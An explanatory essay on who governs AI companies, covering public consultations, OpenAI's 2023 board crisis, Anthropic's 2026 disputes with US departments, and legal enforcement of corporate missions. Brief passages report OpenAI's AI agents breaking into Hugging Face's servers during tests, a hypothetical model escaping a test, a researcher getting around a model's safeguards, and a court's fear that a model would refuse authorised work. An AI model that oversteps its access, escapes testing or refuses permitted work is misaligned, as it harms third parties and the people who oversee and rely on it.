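Suppose group A is four times the size of group B. A statement with 95% support in A and 70% in B has 90% support overall but scores 0.665. Another with 86% support in each group scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would get in, despite having less support overall. The organisers chose that cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

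This method protects a minority from being outvoted, but it leaves out the questions that divide people most. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public constitution included neither position. Anthropic would still have to decide how a model should handle such questions.

According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts and values. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small research model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well in maths and language, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, although Anthropic described the difference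 as small.

The experiment shows that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct way to measure that. They also trained both models on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set the question, and Anthropic was free to ignore the answer, so the exercise was a consultation. Anthropic did say, when it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, that it had added a principle about respect for disability rights that came from this research. But the much longer constitution it published in January 2026 was again mainly the work of its staff. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also credits outside reviewers and several Claude models.

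Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that the new document neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor incorporates its lessons. It's hard to tell whether those lessons influenced the document indirectly. His broader point is stronger. Anthropic has been open about the values it wants Claude to have, but publishing those values does not give the people who live with Claude any authority over what they are.

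Anthropic's later exercises have also been consultations. In its survey of almost 52,000 Americans, 47% chose legal liability for AI companies as one of the best ways to make AI serve humanity, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. The company plans to repeat the survey but has not promised to do what respondents want. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that Anthropic has also held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as a person's conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved less in several tests when it had the tool. Although this discussion influenced the research, Anthropic chose the guests and the idea to test.

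### OpenAI's grants and survey

In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked their priorities for making AI safe. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* records that OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them, though OpenAI did not agree to adopt them.

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced grants for experiments in public decision-making. OpenAI said in its call for proposals, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI*, that the experiments were not "intended to be binding for decisions", at least for now. Nearly 1,000 teams applied from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten, and each received $100,000. OpenAI set the overall subject, while the teams designed their own methods and recruited their own participants.

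OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the funded teams learned. One team produced guidelines that received more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. But many teams found that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online were often more optimistic about AI than the general public, and speech recognition software performed poorly in several Philippine languages. These findings can help anyone designing a consultation, but the grants gave participants no power over OpenAI. Landemore, who advised the programme, has since written that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

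OpenAI formed a team to continue the work, which led to a survey about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose the prompts and had AI models write four possible answers to each. Participants each ranked the answers for five to 20 prompts and explained their choices.

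Few people would read the whole Model Spec, so OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec's rules. The model's choices matched participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the written rules reflect participants' preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model could have predicted what people would like even where the Model Spec was unclear.

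Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes and sent them through OpenAI's internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers that participants had not been asked about, such as the use of a more permissive model for mass political persuasion. That is a sensible reason to hesitate, but OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants and asked again. It did not check the final proposals with them either. The survey influenced a product more than most of these exercises do, but it was still a consultation because OpenAI wrote the questions and judged the answers.

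### Meta's forums and its Oversight Board

Meta has consulted people through Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use deliberative polling. A representative sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, asks experts questions and then answers the questionnaire again. Unlike an ordinary survey, this shows what people think after they have had some time to learn about the issues.

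The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) and Meta's *Community Forums* give attendance for the two Meta forums on generative AI. The 2022 figure comes from Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

| Date | Countries | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 countries | Nearly 6,500 | Harassment in virtual reality |
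| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How AI agents should interact with users |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Uses of AI agents and safeguards for them |

Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for the 2025 forum. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks but became more open to it if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofits checked the briefing material for balance, and more companies were due to join another forum in 2026.

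The forums focused on product and policy choices that interested the companies. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the exercise a "public consultation", and consultation is also its rung on Arnstein's ladder. Meta did not commit to following the results, and it is difficult to trace a particular change in its products to them. Participants could say that an agent should ask before spending their money, but they could not decide whether Meta should release the agent.

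Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, lets outsiders review the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board's charter requires Meta to carry out a ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but can reject.

The difference matters because a policy affects far more people than a single post. Meta must restore a photograph if the board rules that it was wrongly removed, but if the board recommends rewriting the rule that led to the removal, Meta can keep the rule and go on removing other photographs. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making those changes hastily, but it had no power to stop them.

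On Arnstein's ladder, the board has delegated power over posts and an advisory role on policy. But its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, are not ordinary citizens, and Meta picked the first co-chairs and helped them choose other members. An AI company could copy the arrangement by letting a panel overrule its decisions to ban users. The public would gain more from a binding say over training rules or releases, but none of the companies' consultations has offered that.

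### Whether ordinary people can decide

Many people know little about how AI works, and some of the suggestions in Anthropic's experiment were too vague to use. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post for the Odyssean Institute, cites "AI should be more convenient" as an example and blames the organisers for giving participants too little background. Those participants voted on statements without discussing them or hearing from experts, so their answers are weak evidence of what an assembly could do.

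Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion is a better test. Its 99 randomly selected members spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. They recommended a much more liberal law, and about two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. The assembly handled a difficult moral and legal subject and reached conclusions broadly in line with public opinion.

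A further problem with AI is that many of the experts work for the companies under discussion. Aytac suggests adversarial proceedings, in which specialists argue opposing positions in front of the citizens, who could also recruit their own experts. This would help citizens decide, for example, how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. It would help less with judging whether a safety test was technically sound, because the citizens might only be choosing the more persuasive expert.

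A lottery doesn't guarantee a representative group, because most people decline the invitation. The organisers of the United Kingdom's 2020 climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households, then chose 110 of the volunteers to match the population by age, education, concern about climate change and other characteristics. Organisers of an AI assembly could similarly match people by their attitude to AI. This would correct for the optimism OpenAI's grant teams found among online recruits, but not for everything else that makes someone willing to give up several weekends.

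Deliberation can also change people's views, for good or bad reasons. Researchers can check how much by questioning similar people who did not take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes such a comparison in October 2025, when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. A comparison group can show that discussion changed people's views, but not whether it improved their judgment.

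### Whose public, and how quickly?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they serve humanity, so an assembly of Americans would leave out most of the people they say they serve. A global lottery for 100 seats would give Americans about four, and the US government might not accept a foreign majority's decision about an American company. Participants in some countries might also be afraid to speak freely.

Landemore and her colleagues Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang propose in Fortune (2023) that the United Nations commission a global process, because the UN has the best claim to legitimacy across borders. Separate groups, including AI specialists and former members of citizens' assemblies, would design and run it. A small precedent is the Global Assembly, which in 2021 brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. The UN secretary-general endorsed the assembly, but no government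 had to follow its advice.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, quoted in the Odyssean Institute's post, objects that democratising AI directly takes much effort and is the wrong response. He would instead make existing government institutions more democratic. Their decisions already bind companies, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. Abiri also wants public institutions to hold authority, though he would let citizens help write the principles for training AI. Neither approach does much for people whose government has no influence over the developer.

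Even a government's promise may not ensure that the public's proposals are carried out. In France, President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". The convention's 150 members met over nine months and influenced an ambitious climate law, but Macron rejected some of their proposals and his government weakened others. An AI company could avoid a similar dispute by stating in advance which recommendations it would have to adopt.

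A company may release several AI models in the nine months an assembly takes to finish its work. In August 2026 Landemore proposed doing the work in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult people around the world and draft a set of principles within months. People would then test and revise the draft in online discussions with one another. Finally, national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly could approve or replace it. She notes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week.

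The companies would have the most control over the fastest stage, because they would supply the models used to ask the questions and summarise the answers. The consultation would also miss people who don't use those models. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She wants several models to check one another and results to be reported by region, so that summaries don't hide real disagreements. She also points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations improved them, though the excluded women lived under those constitutions for decades.

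An assembly could decide in advance which tests a model must pass and what should happen if it fails, so it wouldn't need to approve every release. It could meet again when the technology changes. OpenAI also saw a case for repeating public consultations, because its grant teams had found that opinions changed quickly. But rules written in advance can't cover everything. If a company learned on a Friday that its newest model had escaped from a test, someone would need the authority to act that weekend.

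## Who actually decides in a crisis

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023 and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back. Altman's supporters could not outvote the directors, but they included nearly all the staff and the company's largest investor. People who trust formal votes tend to think the directors' power was sound but they used it badly. Others think that power was never worth much, because an AI company can't run if its researchers quit or its suppliers of computers withdraw.

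Much of the evidence about that week became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company and now owns a competitor, accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. The case went to trial in spring 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

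### From the vote to the job offer

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote in choosing its members. Three seats belonged to Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three belonged to Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

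Toner and McCauley had found out about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. McCauley also testified that Altman had falsely claimed legal clearance for launching a model in India without a safety review, according to The Next Web. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site, reported from the trial that Sutskever wrote a report at the other directors' request, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

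Much of Sutskever's material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Sutskever said under oath that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

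The four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. On the night of Thursday, 16 November, they told Murati she would be interim chief executive, which gave her less than a day to prepare. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no say in the decision. In a short public statement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example.

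The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. That weekend, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

By Saturday, Microsoft was preparing a place for them to go. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 that morning that he had an idea. By evening, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, which the company could register when the state office opened on Monday. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, while the other directors were more receptive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

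Altman went back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday, but the directors refused to reinstate him. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) reproduces his post, in which he also said he looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft would therefore keep access to Altman whether he ran OpenAI or worked for Microsoft.

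Microsoft estimated that taking on the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and replace the shares they stood to lose. That averages about $32 million for each of roughly 770 employees. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella said in court, according to Courthouse News. He explained that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or starting a new AI company.

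### The staff letter

On Monday, 20 November, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter to the board. It had about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

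The signatories wanted every director to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, which "has assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (quoted in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports that the signatories also complained that they had repeatedly asked the directors for specific facts and never received written evidence.

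Sutskever signed the letter. Three days after voting to dismiss Altman, he was demanding his return.

Employees had also been expecting to sell shares soon in a deal led by Thrive Capital, an investment firm, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01% holding was worth $8.6 million. Employees of private companies can rarely sell their shares, so a deal like this may be their only chance for years. If most of the staff left, OpenAI would be worth far less and the sale would probably collapse.

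Microsoft's offer made it much easier for employees to carry out their threat to resign. They could move together to a well-funded laboratory. Otherwise, those who quit would have had to look for jobs and might have lost their unvested shares, the ones they had not yet worked long enough to keep. Employees were already telling Altman they would resign before Nadella announced the offer, so it didn't create the revolt.

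The signatures are a poor measure of how many people supported Altman. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Others may have signed because their colleagues had. Once 500 people had threatened to leave, anyone who didn't sign risked staying at a company that had lost about two-thirds of its workforce.

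Staff said in their letter the directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner had said something similar. A charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity might reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. But the directors still needed employees in the meantime, and few people will stay at a company to help shut it down.

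### Investors, customers and the settlement

OpenAI's financial backers supported the staff. Thrive was trying to arrange Altman's return, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly called on Shear to quit. Several venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI explored legal action to make the board reverse its decision, though it wasn't clear what claim they would bring against a board whose first duty was to the company's mission.

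Some customers contacted the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI stopped functioning. Competitors were also recruiting OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of researchers who sent him their CVs. The directors could therefore lose staff and income even if Microsoft withdrew its offer.

Nadella, meanwhile, told Microsoft's customers that they would be fine either way. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he said, meaning that Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's technology. He testified that he was trying to calm customers, according to The American Bazaar. His remark also described a real weakness in the board's position, since Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, expected to keep both the technology and many of the people who had made it if OpenAI fell apart.

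On Tuesday, 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. GeekWire later reported the names from an unredacted version of the texts. Scott objected strongly to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he opposed both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined OpenAI's board.

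Microsoft did not get its way on every board candidate. Its president, Brad Smith, thought former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers was too unpredictable, but Altman was willing to accept him, and Summers got a seat. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that OpenAI's board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The board was free to do so, but Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff was still open at the time.

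That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined him. Altman gave up his board seat and agreed to an investigation into the events behind his dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that outside lawyers had found his conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board.

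| Party | Formal right | Pressure it used | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four directors | To dismiss the chief executive and choose the board | Refused to resign until Tuesday | An investigation, a seat for D'Angelo, and Altman off the board for about four months |
| Altman and Brockman | Two of six board votes, until Friday | Prepared to leave and take the staff with them | Their jobs, but not their board seats |
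| Employees | None over the board | Threatened to resign together | Altman's return, three directors' departure, and a share sale that went ahead |
| Microsoft | Approval of certain major decisions, but no board seat | Offered everyone a job and objected to some candidates | A stable partner, and influence over who joined the board |
| Other investors | None over the board | Lobbied and considered suing | Altman's return |
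| Customers | Only those in their contracts | Approached competitors | Continued service |
| The public | None | None | No seat and no explanation |

OpenAI's directors were supposed to act for humanity, but hardly anyone outside the industry could influence what happened. A nurse in Manila who thought the board was right could not resign from OpenAI, withdraw an investment or sue. If she paid for ChatGPT, she could have cancelled, but that would have hurt the directors as much as Altman. The public was also badly informed, and many of the directors' reasons came out only because a wealthy competitor sued OpenAI.

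None of the people choosing the new board represented the public either. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why nobody he had suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

### Three crises in 2026

Governments played no part in the 2023 crisis, but they can overrule shareholders, staff and guardians. Anthropic had disputes with two US government departments in the first half of 2026.

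The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to drop those limits. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, which barred it from the department's systems, and Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

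Anthropic argues that the law entitled it to notice and a chance to respond before Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In August a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation under another law was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision, two to one.

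The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed several similar rulings since 2018.

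Hegseth and Anthropic's leaders made the main decisions, and judges reviewed them afterwards. Neither soldiers who might depend on Claude nor people the military might use it to watch or attack had any part in the talks. Unlike American voters, people in other countries can't replace the US government, and Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, as the court described it, covered only Americans.

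The Commerce Department acted faster. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government decided that foreigners would lose access, but Americans lost it too because of how Anthropic chose to comply. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

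Officials had acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it. Amazon's stock in Anthropic carries almost no votes, but Jassy's report led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best products, which no shareholder proposal could have achieved. Amazon may not have wanted them withdrawn, and many people would want a company to tell the government about a security flaw, whoever owned shares in the developer.

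Customers received no warning. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said that even the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that those who lost access included people in allied countries who defend computer networks. They could not vote in American elections and had no way to object before the order took effect.

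On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Anthropic then restored Fable worldwide. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration has since drawn up a framework for access to new models, but had not published that either by mid-October.

As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI decided that its AI agents should break into Hugging Face's servers. The human decision that mattered came earlier, when executives reportedly continued tests despite two employees' warnings. Outsiders can't tell whether those warnings reached the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, because its proceedings are confidential.

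Hugging Face and the developers who store their work there were exposed to a test they had never agreed to. They couldn't take precautions because they didn't know about it. The public heard about it in July, after the break-in.

The two employees had no more formal power than the 747 who signed the 2023 letter, and much less influence. The 747 could shut down the company by leaving, and they wanted the same result as its largest investor. The two employees wanted slower tests, and executives could ignore them and carry on working. Staff pressure may therefore be weakest when only a few specialists understand a danger, although that is when their knowledge would be most useful.

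Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests that money does not always decide. Anthropic kept its limits even though it says the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before its share sale, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It could afford to lose the Pentagon because it had other customers, whereas OpenAI's directors could not have replaced nearly all of their researchers.

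### Why OpenAI's directors gave way

One explanation is that OpenAI's board was weak. It had recently lost several members, and Sutskever said under oath that the remaining directors rushed the dismissal because they were inexperienced. They appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Sutskever held one of their four votes and worked every day with the people who were about to revolt. When he changed sides, only three directors held out. Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", though he was not a neutral judge.

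A more experienced board could have found a successor whom researchers respected and asked Microsoft in advance whether it would keep supplying computing power. The directors already had the legal power they needed. No investor could remove them, no court overturned their decision, and they reversed it by their own vote. The voting rights that now protect the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust would therefore not, by themselves, have changed the result.

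Another explanation is that the directors communicated badly. They had a long report full of screenshots, but staff complained that they received no written evidence. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation either. Without one, employees could easily believe that the directors had acted out of jealousy or incompetence. The directors may have worried about leaks or legal claims, but their silence let Altman's supporters explain the dismissal instead.

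Poor communication can't be the whole explanation, because two people who knew the evidence well also turned against the board. Sutskever wrote the report and then signed the staff letter. Murati supplied much of the report's material, yet by Monday she was publicly siding with the staff. Since even Sutskever changed sides, reading the report probably wouldn't have won over most of his colleagues.

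The directors didn't need most employees to stay, though. If the report had persuaded 300 of the 770 to stay, OpenAI might have kept its products running while it hired replacements. Those who wanted to leave would also have been less sure that everyone else would leave too. Publishing the evidence might therefore have saved the board even if most employees still disagreed with the directors.

Dependence on staff and capital best explains Sutskever's change of mind. He testified that he supported Altman's return because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He did not say that he had stopped believing his own report. Campbell signed for a similar reason. Both thought OpenAI would not survive without Altman, which can be a reason for someone who cares about a mission to give way.

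Staff and investors were powerful mainly in combination. Microsoft had a contractual right to approve certain major decisions, including mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, but apparently not the choice of chief executive, since the board gave it only a few minutes' warning. Microsoft's job offer put pressure on the board only because employees were willing to take it. Without that offer, employees could still have left, but they would have scattered among several companies and many would have lost a lot of money.

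Microsoft's contractual right mattered much more in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure. One of the company's executives testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights", yet OpenAI could not complete the change without its approval. OpenAI was also in a hurry because funding led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on finishing by the end of the year. Microsoft received 27% of the new company. Formal rights may count for more when negotiations last for months and there is time to enforce a contract. In November 2023 the directors had only days to act, and their researchers could leave before any court heard the case.

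Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left. On Monday the directors were prepared to test the threat, according to a person with direct knowledge of the talks, but they settled before anyone had to follow through. Moving hundreds of people to a new subsidiary would have taken time, and some might have changed their minds once they heard the board's reasons. The directors did depend on their staff, but they may have overestimated how quickly the company would collapse.

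Campbell agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI needed enormous computing power to build commercial products, but said the mission did not necessarily require it, according to Piedmont Exedra. If she is right, OpenAI's leaders chose to depend on Microsoft's capital when they decided to compete at the largest scale. A guardian who wants to be able to refuse investors in a crisis might have to resist such a choice years earlier.

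### A test that would separate the explanations

A guardian halting the release of a profitable model would be a clearer test than another dismissal of a popular chief executive, because employees might revolt against a dismissal out of personal loyalty. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halted such a release with the full board's support. Suppose also that the directors published the model's test results the same day and already had enough money to cover several months of lost sales.

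If staff and investors still forced the release within a week, the most likely cause would be the company's dependence on them, since neither inexperience nor silence could explain it. If the halt lasted until the company fixed the problem, that would suggest the 2023 board lost largely because of how it acted.

The 2023 directors may have failed because they were weak guardians or because they communicated poorly. Distinguishing these explanations would require a case where an experienced, united board ordered a halt but kept its reasons secret, perhaps because publishing them would show people how to misuse the model. If the staff accepted the halt anyway, preparation and experience probably matter more than explanations. If they threatened to leave but calmed down after a confidential briefing, the 2023 directors' worst mistake was probably keeping their evidence to themselves.

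A delay at Anthropic could help distinguish the influence of staff from that of capital. The company expected its share sales to more than cover the payments due in the year from September 2026. If directors chosen by its trust delayed a model during that year and then backed down, a cash shortage would be an unlikely reason, and pressure from employees or from investors watching the share price would be more plausible.

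These tests are only useful if outsiders hear about them. A guardian's losing fight with the whole staff will quickly make the news, but a guardian that quietly persuades managers to delay a model might never tell anyone. The known cases may therefore make guardians look weaker than they are.

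## Who can enforce a company's duty to humanity

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors let investors push a dangerous model onto the market, a court could in principle hold them to the charity's mission. But someone with standing to bring the claim would have to sue first, and a promise to benefit humanity gives almost nobody standing.

A nurse in Manila is one of the people OpenAI promises to benefit. She might be able to sue over a faulty ChatGPT subscription, or over an attack on her hospital that used one of OpenAI's models, because those injuries would be her own. But she could not sue OpenAI for abandoning its mission, because everyone else would have suffered the same loss.

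### What Delaware law requires of directors

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must balance profit against other interests. Delaware's statute doesn't set the weight of each interest, so two boards could treat safety very differently and both comply.

Under the same statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects her.

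That leaves stockholders, who would find it hard to win a lawsuit over the balance. A director has done her duty if she informed herself, had no conflict of interest, and didn't make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board spent a week studying a model's test results and then released it against the advice of four of its five safety experts. The fifth expert's support would probably protect the directors. A company's charter can also shield directors from paying damages for getting the balance wrong, provided they had no conflict of interest.

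Stockholders can bring such a claim only if they together own at least 2% of the company. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so a 2% stake would have cost about $17 billion. Only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could sue alone.

The threshold is far lower for a company listed on a national exchange, where stock worth $2 million is enough. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which fifty nonprofits could buy together for $40,000 each. The nonprofits would generally need to have owned the stock when the directors made the disputed decision. Anthropic's listing has therefore made it easier to sue its directors, although it has not improved the chances of winning.

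### Attorneys general and charities

Charities faced the same problem long before AI companies did. A medical research fund may help millions of patients, but none of them can claim the money as their own. American states traditionally make their attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for protecting such beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings, elected by the voters of a state of about a million people, therefore represented people all over the world.

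Private parties usually lack standing to enforce a charity's mission because judges fear that charities would otherwise spend their money on lawyers. If anyone could enforce OpenAI's mission, one plaintiff might sue because the company released a medical model too early, and another because patients died while it delayed the release.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, which is property that someone must use for a charitable purpose. That year, in *Holt*, the state's supreme court let trustees and others with a "special interest" sue too, partly because relying on the attorney general alone had practical problems. Trustees are few and already responsible for the charity, so the court thought letting them sue posed little risk of harassment. This history appears in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026),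 a ruling from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreements

Jennings began reviewing OpenAI on 9 October 2024, after reports that it wanted to become a PBC. OpenAI set out its plan that December. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares but have no more control than any other minority shareholder.

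The plan would have taken away humanity's control of the company. It would also have ended most oversight by the attorneys general, who act as humanity's legal representative and whose authority covers charities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that only shareholders could then have acted if the company disregarded its mission.

In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. It still planned to remove the caps on investors' profits, which had reserved returns above a certain level for the nonprofit. The attorneys general negotiated terms over the following months, and Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

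OpenAI signed its agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced its own terms the next day. Each state said it would not object to the restructuring as long as OpenAI kept its commitments, though neither endorsed it. Not For Private Gain counts 20 commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Its terms apply only to OpenAI and the state, so a member of the public probably couldn't sue under it.

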